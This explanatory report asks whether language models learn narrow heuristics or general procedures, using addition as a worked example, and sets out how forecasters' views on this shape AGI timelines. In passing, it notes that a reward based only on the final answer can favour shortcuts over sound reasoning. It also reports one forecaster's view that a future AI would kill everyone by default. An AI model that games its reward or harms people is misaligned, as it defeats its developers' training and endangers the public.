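# Heuristics or General Procedures: How Views of What Language Models Learn Shape Forecasts of AI Capability

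## What the question asks and how an answer enters a forecast

Large language models are programs that produce text, and increasingly code and actions, after training on large collections of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Researchers broadly agree about how developers build these models but disagree about what a model has learned by the end of training. On the heuristics view, it has mostly learned narrow rules that work near its training data. On the general-procedure view, training at a large enough scale increasingly yields procedures that also work on tasks the data never covered. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to favor one view, at least tacitly, because the two imply different things about how well models will handle unfamiliar work, especially original research.

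### How developers build and test a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in detail the stages in which developers make a language model. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most computing power. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts its internal weights until it predicts well what comes next. Scaling means pretraining with more computing power, usually with more data and a larger model, and it accounts for most of the past decade's gains. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded output, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests.

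A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It lets the model do more computation on a hard problem, and developers now train models to produce useful steps. An agent harness, which the report calls scaffolding, is the software around a model that lets it run code, use files and try again after a failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

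### Three ways to add 42 and 34

A program can get 76 from 42 + 34 by memorising the sum. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a complete table of their sums would be small. But a table gives no answer for a pair it doesn't contain.

A model can also add 42 and 34 by using heuristics. In this report, a heuristic is a narrow rule that gives right answers over a limited range of inputs and fails outside it. One rule might be that when the two numbers end in 2 and 4, in either order, the answer ends in 6. Another might be that when the first number is between 40 and 44 and the second is between 30 and 35, the answer is between 70 and 79. Neither rule gives the sum on its own, but 76 is the only number that satisfies both. The same two rules also give the right answer for 44 + 32, even if that sum never appeared in training, so heuristics do generalise a little.

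The program can instead follow a general procedure, a sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including sizes and forms the program never saw in training. In column addition, for example, the program lines the numbers up on the right and works from the rightmost column to the left. In each column, it adds the two digits and the carry from the previous column (zero at the start), writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more.

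The last two methods give different results on ten-digit numbers, such as 4,206,871,953 + 3,418,290,664. The last-digit rule still correctly gives a 7, and a rule about rough size puts the answer between 7 and 8 billion, but a hundred million numbers meet both conditions. Finer size rules would help, but training would have to supply examples for each band. Sums of two-digit numbers fit into 18 bands of ten, while sums of ten-digit numbers need 1.8 billion. Column addition repeats the same step ten times and arrives at 7,625,162,617.

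Addition has become a standard test case for this dispute because the correct procedure is known exactly, as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) notes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked whether models do arithmetic by a robust algorithm or by memorisation. They concluded that several real models do neither and instead rely on heuristics much like those above. Neural networks can learn the full procedure under the right conditions. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks with an external memory tool trained on worked additions of at most five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. But their training examples spelled out the steps, whereas ordinary text presumably contains many more sums that give only the answer than sums that show the working.

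### A difference of degree

The line between heuristics and procedures is not sharp. A collection of addition rules gradually becomes column addition as more rules are added, organised by digit position, and linked so that one rule's output feeds the next. Along the way, the rules are reused more, so the collection works on more cases beyond those it was learned from.

A badly executed procedure can also easily look like a missing one. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and to write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most of the mistakes were ones a careless person makes in column addition, either shifting one number sideways against the other or getting a carry wrong where a column came to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake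 accounted for 87.9% of Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The carrying errors seemed random and independent. If each borderline carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 67% for p = 2% and n = 20.

That pattern fits a general procedure executed unreliably. Their finding that GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three fits less well, because column addition works the same way at every length. GPT-5 apparently did better on those numbers because its input stage cuts digits into groups of three. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, its accuracy largely held up. So the answer can differ between a bare model and the same model in a harness, and forecasts about what AI will do in the world usually concern the model in its harness.

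People are not fully general either. The June 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, which treats generality as a matter of degree, gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, a game that has simple rules but that hardly anyone could play in their head. A commenter on its sequel cited the Wason selection task, a short logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people get it wrong when they go with their first thought. People tend to expect any intelligent system to manage the tasks on which humans generalise easily, and to discount the tasks on which humans fail.

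A heuristic can be a sound method. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) points out that computing relies on heuristics wherever no known method handles every case efficiently. He considers this principled so long as people can define exactly what they want and have some reason to think they cannot achieve it in every case. Addition is unusual in having a short procedure that never fails. Nobody knows of one for designing an experiment or choosing a research question, so for such work "general" can only mean that a method works over a wide range of cases.

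### When a task counts as unfamiliar

The two views differ most over out-of-distribution tasks, which are tasks unlike a model's training examples in content, form or size. There is no agreed test for identifying these tasks when a model has been trained on most public text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers in its glossary to inputs or tasks "not encountered during training". Read literally, that includes nearly every sum of two ten-digit numbers and most long sentences. A useful definition would need a measure of how much a task differs from the training data, but developers disclose little about what that data contains.

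One way around the problem is to study a model small enough that its training data is fully known. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained such a model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos, then gave it stories with more and more misspelt words. They counted how many distinct internal features each text activated. The count rose almost in a straight line, to nearly 30% above normal when every word had a typo, which suggests that text becomes unfamiliar to the model gradually rather than at a sharp boundary. They also tested commercial models, and GPT-4o mini's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in only 5% of the words. It is hard to say whether that text was unfamiliar to GPT-4o mini, which must have seen a great many typos in training because the public web is full of them.

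Models that handle images raise the same difficulty. Researchers used to test on whole categories of objects held out of training, but *OODBench* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as ill-defined once the training data comes from the open world. Eighteen months after *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* was published, its author still knew of no good account of what lies inside and outside the distribution for language models.

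Even if people agreed on the boundary, passing a test would not show that a model has learned the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite list of right answers can rule out every such alternative.

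In its strongest form, the puzzle applies to people as much as to models. Barman and colleagues, following Kripke, reply that other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test is only checked against a fixed record of past judgments. That seems a partial answer at best, since developers also keep correcting their models, for example through reinforcement learning. The practical warning still holds. Some benchmarks labeled out-of-distribution may be quite close to the training data, and success on them is weak evidence of a general procedure.

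Barman and colleagues put more weight on how performance declines. A model that has learned a rule should get worse gradually as inputs get longer, for ordinary reasons such as limited memory. In their addition experiments, accuracy was nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in training and collapsed beyond them. Bie and colleagues found carrying errors that were independent of one another, which would produce a gradual decline.

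A model's failure on a test is as hard to interpret as its success. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, took LLaMA2-7B, an open model that did very badly on a set of abstract puzzles, and retrained only the layer that turns input symbols into numbers. Its scores on some of the puzzles became close to perfect. They compare this to a database that accepts queries only in its own format, which doesn't prove that the database cannot handle abstract relations. But the gains did not always transfer. On harder variants of one puzzle, earlier tuning on scrambled answers helped nearly as much as tuning on correct ones, so most of the benefit came from exposure to the puzzle's vocabulary and little from learning its logic. Yun and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to agree on what an abstract reasoner is, or on what evidence would identify one.

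### What each view predicts

With those reservations, the two views do lead to different expectations in three areas.

| | Heuristics view | General-procedure view |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | Accuracy falls as tasks move away from the training data; each new area needs its own examples | Skills carry over; the errors that remain are mostly slips in execution |
| Original research | Useful help where past work is plentiful, little that goes beyond it | A growing number of original results, as models apply methods to problems without precedent |
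| Sudden gains | Rare, because ability grows piece by piece with the coverage of training | Possible, because one new procedure can replace many rules and improve many tasks at once |

These are tendencies, and the one in the last row is the least reliable. If a model learns hundreds of procedures at different times, its average score can still rise smoothly. The score of a model that has learned only heuristics can also jump if its developers add a large batch of training examples from a field they had neglected.

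### From a view to a forecast

A view about what models learn enters a forecast as a condition. The numbers in the following example are invented. Let the event be that AI systems carry out AI research without human help by some given date. A forecaster puts its chance at 60% if models learn general procedures and at 10% if they do not. If the forecaster gives the two views even odds, the overall forecast is the average weighted by those odds:

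0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Now a new result appears that is four times likelier if models learn general procedures than if they do not. By Bayes' rule the forecaster multiplies the odds by four, from 50:50 to 80:20, and the forecast becomes:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

That factor, here four, determines the size of the update. If people on both sides expected a new benchmark record, the factor is close to one, and the forecast should barely change, even if the score is impressive. A second success by the same model on a similar test is largely the same evidence, so the forecaster cannot multiply by four again.

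Forecasters seldom state all of these numbers. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argued that if language models cannot reason generally, and neither scaling nor scaffolding makes up for it, then dangerous human-level AI is at least one significant breakthrough away. The author gave a 65% chance that the current approach, tools included, would improve to the point of doing original AI research. Less than five months later, after o1-preview (an early OpenAI model with trained chains of thought) had done far better on planning puzzles, the author raised the figure to 80% in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). Neither essay gives the chance of success under each view separately, so other forecasters cannot tell how much of the rise to adopt. The author had warned in a footnote that the question was too loosely defined to bet on.

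The two conditional chances matter as much as the odds between the views, because the gap between the two chances limits how far any evidence about the views can move the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster, also invented, puts the chance at 40% if models learn general procedures and 35% if they learn heuristics. Even odds between the views give a forecast of 37.5%. The same fourfold evidence raises it to 39%, and certainty that models learn general procedures would raise it only to 40%.

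A forecaster can have respectable reasons for holding numbers that close together. One commenter on the second essay argued that it does not matter whether scaling alone produces general reasoning, provided that some mix of training and scaffolding produces it. Someone else might think that AI companies can create enough training examples from their own field for narrow rules to suffice there, or that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow research whichever view is correct. A forecaster who holds any of these beliefs would learn more about the date from the supply of chips or the quality of agent harnesses than from another test of how models do addition.

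## The view that models accumulate heuristics

People who doubt that today's methods will produce generally capable AI usually argue in four steps. First, training data is so vast that recall can look like reasoning. Second, being good at a task is different from being able to learn new tasks efficiently. Third, each new ability therefore needs its own data or reward. Fourth, progress therefore depends on what training covers, and it slows where data runs out or results cannot be checked automatically. The best-known proponents of this view do not all accept every step, and they disagree most about how much the slowdown matters. Most of them deny that larger language models alone will lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

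### Recall from a very large store

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the bluntest account of what models have learned. Ruthenis pictures all possible problems as a space in which a model is competent only at scattered points and in their immediate surroundings. The points are problems whose solutions are in the training data. He thinks models seem more broadly competent because nobody has a good idea of which solutions the data contains. His main evidence is how uneven models are. People have weak subjects too, but a person who can do one task can normally do a very similar one, whereas a model may do the first superbly and fail at the second.

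Ruthenis also blames users for part of the impression. Someone who brainstorms with a model picks out the promising idea, drops the rest, and credits the model with good judgment. He thinks that models left to themselves choose the good ideas no more often than chance. He admits that the missing piece looks small, but says it has looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5 or even GPT-2 and nobody has fixed it.

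Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science, took a more generous view. Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, compared the training data to a dense net that fills almost none of the space of possible questions. Nearly every question falls between the strands but close to one, and the model applies the way of thinking that strand reflects. Wyeth rejected the label "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for programs that only recombine text, and credited models with discovering some underlying rules. On this view, models do have procedures, but these come from human writing and work only as far as a question resembles something people have already written.

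Both pictures explain failures more easily than they predict them. Someone who holds either one can say after a failure that the problem was too far from the data, or after a success that a solution was nearby. Either picture therefore fits any record of results unless someone can say beforehand which of two similar tasks a model will get wrong. Ruthenis's claim about similar tasks comes closest to being testable, because if competence consists of isolated points, small changes to a task should often cause the model to fail.

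### Skill and what it costs

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, draws a distinction between skill and intelligence on which much of this view depends. Skill is how well a system does a given task. Intelligence, by Chollet's definition, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task to almost any level by giving it enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. A high score is therefore little evidence of intelligence unless one knows how much of each the system was given.

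Chollet also gave the definition a mathematical form. Leaving out the weights and averages, a system's score for learning one task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system had before it started practising, and experience is the relevant information it gained while practising. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution goes beyond what the practice contained. The full definition averages this ratio over many tasks and many possible courses of practice.

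Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs reach the same standard at a new card game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Both begin with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and scores 0.6 / (20 + 10) = 0.02. The other needs 2,980 units and scores 0.6 / (20 + 2,980) = 0.0002. By this measure the first program is a hundred times as intelligent, even though they play equally well. If the longer practice also covered more of the situations that arise in play, the generalisation difficulty for the second program would be lower than 0.6 and the gap would be wider.

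Chollet built a benchmark, ARC, on this idea. Each puzzle has its own rule, shown through a few examples, so practice on earlier puzzles should help only a little. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he favors combining neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces the given examples.

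The distinction matters more for forecasts about some kinds of work than others. A company that wants a model to draft insurance letters can ignore how much practice the model needed, because the cost of training is spread over millions of letters. The need for practice is harder to ignore in research, where a new project often involves something nobody has practised. Chollet's definition therefore gives more support to doubts that AI can do research than to doubts that it can do office work.

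### One ability at a time

In a letter to readers, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how laboratories improve their models. Pretraining on the public web gave models knowledge of many subjects at once, but after laboratories had used nearly all the open text, further gains took more labor. To improve a model at one programming language, or at a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data on it, remove poor text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. People generalise more widely after far less reading and practice. Ng suggests that people may learn continuously from feedback or represent images better, and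 that other mechanisms remain unknown.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares this effort to the era of expert systems, when engineers coded specialists' rules into programs by hand. Now companies pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions with example answers and reasoning, and the model is trained on them. The essay treats this expense as a reason to expect AGI slightly later, on the grounds that a system with the core ability to learn would not need so much help.

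That is fair evidence that models learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence that there is a limit to what they can learn. Companies may buy examples because they work quickly, even if a model could eventually manage without them. People also learn medicine from years of worked cases. Models now do some of the work of building training environments, which lowers the price of adding each ability. If the price falls fast enough, models can gain a wide range of abilities piece by piece. Ng himself expects piecemeal improvement, together with the limited generalisation models do show, to keep progress rapid.

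Ruthenis expected much less, because reinforcement learning depends on rewards and no simple check can score a business strategy or a choice of research topic. In *A Bear Case* he predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in fixed settings but that they would fail outside them. He doubted that even mathematics was fully checkable, since software can verify a proof but cannot easily predict whether an idea will reshape a field.

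Wyeth based his doubts on how models compute. He first wrote that training on next-token prediction made deliberation across tokens (words or pieces of words) essentially impossible. A commenter, hmys, pointed out that in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, each position in a text can use internal results computed at earlier positions. Training therefore favors computing results at the tenth word that will be useful at the hundredth. Wyeth conceded that this correction removed "a fairly load-bearing part" of his model, and he amended the post.

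Another commenter, williawa, then showed that a limit remains. Whenever information passes to a later position, it also moves up a layer, so no chain of internal steps can be longer than the number of layers. A longer text gives the model more material, but it doesn't allow a longer chain unless the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Wyeth expected this written chain of thought to disappoint because, he argued, nobody knew how to turn a rich thought into a string of symbols without losing what matters.

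### Melanie Mitchell on measurement

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more cautious claim than Ruthenis or Wyeth. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast, she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" whose mechanisms differ from human ones. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and sets out six principles for better assessment.

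One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. Careful testing showed that he was responding to small unintended movements by the people watching, and he did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. His method was a heuristic that depended on a condition nobody had thought to vary.

Mitchell's position is compatible with strong results, and the same conversation also covers recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. If models solve problems by unfamiliar means, their scores on exams written for humans are a poor guide to what else they can do, and may overstate or understate it. A forecaster who agrees with her should use wider error bars, but it is less clear that the forecast should be lower.

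### The predictions and what came of them

| Holder | Prediction | Date or test |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Each much larger model brings a smaller improvement than the one before | GPT-5, then GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 by 2029 |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Models probably beat FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | End of 2025 |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Language models become widely used tools, without AGI or broadly capable agents | The 2030s |
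| Wyeth, February 2025 | Human-level AI is probably decades away | A sound, fairly novel physics or mathematics paper with a model as main contributor would change his mind |
| Wyeth, later in 2025 | Measurements of task length reveal that much recent progress is illusory | Before they reach eight hours |
| Ng, undated | Progress stays rapid but piecemeal, without AGI in just a few years | No exact date |
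| Chollet, undated | Scaling up language models does not lead to AGI | No date |

Wyeth revised his views the most. His profile page records that by mid-2025 he put the chance of AGI within a few years below 50%, but high enough to change how he worked. He still expected later measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person, to count against the optimists. That autumn he was still discounting reports of proofs by language models, sometimes because an expert had steered the model for so long that the model's own contribution was unclear.

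By the end of 2025 Wyeth thought his February account was not holding up very well. He had underestimated how far chain-of-thought reasoning could scale, and he had doubted that the techniques used for text prediction would also work for reinforcement learning. In early 2026 he lost a bet on task lengths because of Claude Opus 4.6's METR score. He then considered very short timelines more likely than not and said the predictions in his February 2025 post were probably wrong. He thought one related expectation had held up, that laboratories would struggle to get models to reason well in internal vectors instead of text.

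The lost bet is weaker evidence against the heuristics view than it seems, because others were surprised too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who had joined METR, describes predictions for 2026 that looked much too conservative about a month later. When those predictions were made, the record was about five hours at a 50% success rate. If people with quite different views of what models learn also guessed too low, the lost bet gives little reason to favor one view over another. Wyeth's own diagnosis is more informative, because he had given a specific reason why written reasoning would not help models much, and it helped them much more than he expected.

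In March 2025, Ruthenis expected the probability of rival accounts to "evaporate by this year's end", but gave about 20% to the possibility that people could assemble language models into something that takes off. In September, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, yet he still put roughly 20% on their proving transformative or catastrophic. The remaining probability had hardly moved, with less than four months left in the year.

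His predictions are hard to score. His prediction about GPT-5 was meant for a model trained with about a hundred times the computing power of GPT-4, and he expected OpenAI to give the name to a combination of existing systems, so comparing the products called GPT-4 and GPT-5 does not settle it. He qualified his FrontierMath prediction by adding that the benchmark might also stand for years. His claim that models were as bad at staying on target through long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5 looks weaker given the five-hour record, even if, as he objects, METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

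In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis also wrote that if models solved mathematics, the consequences might invalidate the rest of his predictions, but he never defined "solved". In the second half of 2026, after large numbers of AI agents working in parallel had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, he still thought deep learning generalised poorly and tended to stay close to a lookup table. He called the mathematics that AI had produced so far "conceptually stale". His demand for new concepts predates that result, since he had already doubted in the March 2025 post that proving conjectures faster would shift paradigms. But he did not mention new concepts when he stated the exception for mathematics.

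Ruthenis did change his standard on another test, the game Pokémon. A critic of the March 2025 post complained that he would change his mind only once AI was practically AGI already, and listed his conditions as finishing Pokémon in one attempt, solving coding, or making people unnecessary for decisions. In 2026 someone asked him why successive models had become better at Pokémon without specific training on it. He guessed that skills had carried over from practice at using computers, and said that a long task made of familiar steps requires only competence at each kind of step. He said the hard cases are those in which an agent must find a new way to divide up the work and notice when it has gone off course, and he no longer counted Pokémon among them. The newer criterion is clearer than the old list, but it is also harder to meet, and he proposed it after models had improved.

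A commenter on *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* observed that Chollet has acknowledged OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which beat the first version of ARC, as a significant breakthrough. ARC now has a harder successor. Replacing a beaten test is consistent with his definition, which implies that any fixed test loses its value once developers can produce skill at it with enough practice and computing power. But if beaten tests are replaced, no single record score can count heavily against his view. It would be better to check whether models need less and less practice and computing power for each new kind of puzzle.

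### From a missing idea to a date

Holders of the heuristics view who think AGI needs a new idea disagree about when it will arrive. Wyeth originally saw the history of AI as a series of occasional shocks over decades, from the perceptron of 1958, an early neural network, to the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and then to language models. He argued that after each advance, human-level generality had turned out to be further off than people thought. Ruthenis commented that he expected the singularity (an abrupt takeoff in AI capability) sometime in the 2030s even if Wyeth's account was correct. In *A Bear Case* he roughly guessed that AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, because he thought few insights were still missing. He did not offer his skepticism about language models as reassurance, because he expected the new approach to kill everyone within a year by default.

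Scott Alexander disputes the inference from "AGI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is far off" in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He asks how different the new paradigm has to be. Some skeptics, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to keep deep learning and drop language models. Others, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, would combine insights from deep learning with something else. In either case, AGI would build on much of the same research as current systems. Alexander dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen, and asks how long another advance of each size should take.

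For an estimate he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a given time should be expected to last about as long again. His figures match a simple formula. If the last such advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

a / (a + t)

With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9 / 18, or 50%, and the chance of waiting more than three is 9 / 12, or 75%. So there is a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander notes that people who think language models alone will reach AGI expect it to take about that long.

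This is enough to refute the inference he is attacking. It does not show that AGI is near, because the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as large as the transformer, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years for one as large as deep learning. These long waits are as likely as the short ones he emphasises. The estimate also covers only a single advance of a given size. If AGI needs two in succession, the chance of having both within three years is well below 25%.

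Alexander leans toward the early end partly because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will increasingly add to their work. He adds that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. If language models did stop improving, he expects that companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and that progress would then resume where it stopped.

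In a comment under Wyeth's post, Vladimir Nesov disagrees with Alexander about what would happen after a stall. In early 2025 Nesov estimated that training systems would grow from 20 megawatts for GPT-4 to 5 gigawatts between 2028 and 2030, and that raw computing power would rise about 2,000-fold by 2028. An increase this large concentrates the chance of major progress in those years, whatever that chance is. If it brought little progress, he expected the 2030s to be slower without new ideas. Alexander's prediction of a few months of confusion assumes that investors would keep paying for enormous computers after the method that justified them had stopped working.

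It also matters whether language models can help find the design that replaces them. Wyeth took this possibility only somewhat seriously in February 2025. He pointed out that the internet is also useful to programmers, and it did not set off a runaway increase in the speed of programming. Ruthenis, despite his doubts, said in 2026 that language models are ultimately capable of advances like the move to the transformer from recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token after another. He does not regard better algorithms as a major source of recent progress. But if the missing idea is no bigger than the transformer, a system made mostly of heuristics might be able to find it.

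## The view that training produces general procedures

Wyeth and Ruthenis think AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Their opponents think the ingredients are already in use, and that a large network trained on enough varied material ends up with general procedures because those perform best in training. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that followed the announcement of OpenAI's GPT-3, makes the case at length. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input. Branwen concluded that larger networks with more data and computing power would keep gaining abilities without needing a new design each time.

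### What prediction demands

Researchers can measure a model's prediction error in bits per character, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that would still have to be answered to identify the next character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. By Branwen's rough figures, learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits. Humans have an error of about 0.7 bits.

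Branwen's argument concerns the errors that remain once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer or describing dead characters as alive. There are far too many possible situations for word statistics to cover, so to avoid these errors the model would have to represent what the text describes, and in that sense model whatever produced the text.

Language models trained on the games of weak chess players went on to play better than any game in their training data, according to *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Nicholas Carlini, 2025). This is a counterexample to the worry that a model of human writing can be no better than the writers. Weak players plausibly share many of their good moves but make different mistakes, so a model of what they have in common beats each of them. Playing this well takes more than recall, though this evidence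 is limited to chess.

Branwen's argument is hard to dispute at the limit, because a program that predicted every text as well as a person does could do any job that consists of writing. But models might never reach that limit, and Branwen had long found the reasoning "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. There might not be enough of the necessary text. A model might use up its capacity on facts and surface patterns, or models of its design might stop improving well short of human performance. GPT-3 changed his mind because its error kept falling at the predicted rate, which resolved the last worry for models up to that size but not the other two.

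### When a procedure costs less than rules

To explain why a network would learn a procedure when it could store answers, Branwen pictures a large network as many smaller models competing to fit the data. In this picture, the models that memorise learn fastest and lead early in training. But they need more space as examples accumulate, and eventually a model that computes the answers is simpler than one that stores them.

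Addition illustrates when an algorithm might take up less space in a network than a table of answers. Column addition needs 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, plus instructions for moving from column to column. A table of two-digit sums needs 8,100 entries, one of three-digit sums 810,000, and one of four-digit sums 81 million. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that an addition algorithm would take up. If so, the two-digit table would take less space than the algorithm, and the three-digit table would take far more.

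Branwen's comparison between a table and a true procedure leaves out heuristics, which take much less capacity than a table and are nearly as accurate on the short sums common in ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues found that several real models use heuristics to add, although arithmetic was Branwen's own example of a skill that training would turn into a true procedure.

Learning the full procedure can lower a model's error very little. In the ten-digit sum discussed earlier, rules about the last digit and the rough size left a hundred million candidates. A model that had also learned column addition would lower its error on that answer by log₂(100,000,000), or about 26.6 bits. If one such sum appeared in every ten million characters of training text (an invented figure), the full procedure would lower the average error by less than three millionths of a bit per character. Branwen estimates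 that choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the error by a little under 0.02 bits, thousands of times more.

He acknowledges this problem in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), noting that a model will memorise a great many facts before it benefits from learning to reason, because facts help all the time and reasoning only occasionally. The capacity argument is therefore strongest for procedures that many kinds of text reuse, such as keeping track of who knows what, because the capacity they take up improves many predictions, and weakest for long addition. So addition, though a convenient test of what a model has learned, may be an unfair guide to how it handles everything else.

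The variety of training data matters as well as its quantity. Branwen cites experiments with simple video games in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. The capacity argument predicts this pattern, but it cannot be used to calculate in advance how many levels, or how many research projects, would be enough.

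### What a transformer can compute

Because a transformer has a limited number of layers, it can carry out a long procedure only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. To add two 1,000-digit numbers, it could write down one digit and the carry, use the carry in the next column, and repeat the same short step for every column.

Theorists have shown that this is enough for general computation. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites two papers that show it, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* and *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A system is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Real models can handle only a few hundred thousand tokens at once, but Carlini thinks this hardly matters in practice. An ordinary computer also has finite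 memory, and people still consider it a general-purpose machine.

These results refute the claim that transformers are incapable in principle of general reasoning. They provide almost no evidence about what any actual model has learned, because training may not find suitable weights even though they exist. Branwen made a similar point about universal methods such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that solves the whole problem of AI on paper but would need an impossible amount of computing power to run. Someone who holds the heuristics view can accept both theorems without changing their forecasts.

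### What reward adds

Ordinary text is poor training data for long reasoning. A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* pointed out that even textbooks leave most of the steps implicit, since readers can fill them in. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model produce its own steps. Carlini gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which turned its model v3 into the reasoning model r1 by giving it many hard problems and rewarding correct answers.

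Training should favor habits that work on many problems. Checking a solution by substituting it into the original equation helps with thousands of algebra questions, so training strengthens that habit thousands of times. A trick that suits one question gets strengthened only when that question comes up.

The weak point is that a check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess or a shortcut as much as sound reasoning. Whether training favors general procedures over shortcuts depends on how varied the problems are and how often the shortcuts fail. There is also a dispute about where the procedures come from. Another commenter argued that a model deteriorates if this later training takes it too far from its pretrained behavior, so reward probably makes a model better at using the abilities it already has, without making it much smarter. The post's author replied that this argument depends on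 o1's training having resembled reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that rewards the answers people prefer, and asked whether anyone outside OpenAI knew enough to say that it did. If the commenter is right, general procedures have to come mostly from pretraining, where the incentive to learn rare ones is weak.

### Branwen's forecasts

Branwen drew on a formula that OpenAI had fitted to its models, in which prediction error depends on the computing power *C* used in training:

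error = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

For GPT-3, with *C* at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), this gives 1.73. A thousand times as much computing power would bring the error to 1.24. Branwen then asked what a model with that error could do, and answered that he did not know and knew of nobody who did. This is a serious gap in any forecast made from the scaling hypothesis, because the curve predicts how well a model will guess text, and someone still has to judge which abilities a given improvement requires.

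His qualitative predictions about the technology were more accurate. In 2020 he asked whether developers would soon be discussing a system 100 times larger, trained on 100 times the data, including images and video, and used as the core of an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 he added a note answering "Roughly, yes." He was less accurate about companies. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he expected the large firms to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out about six months later, and he now calls this his most important wrong prediction.

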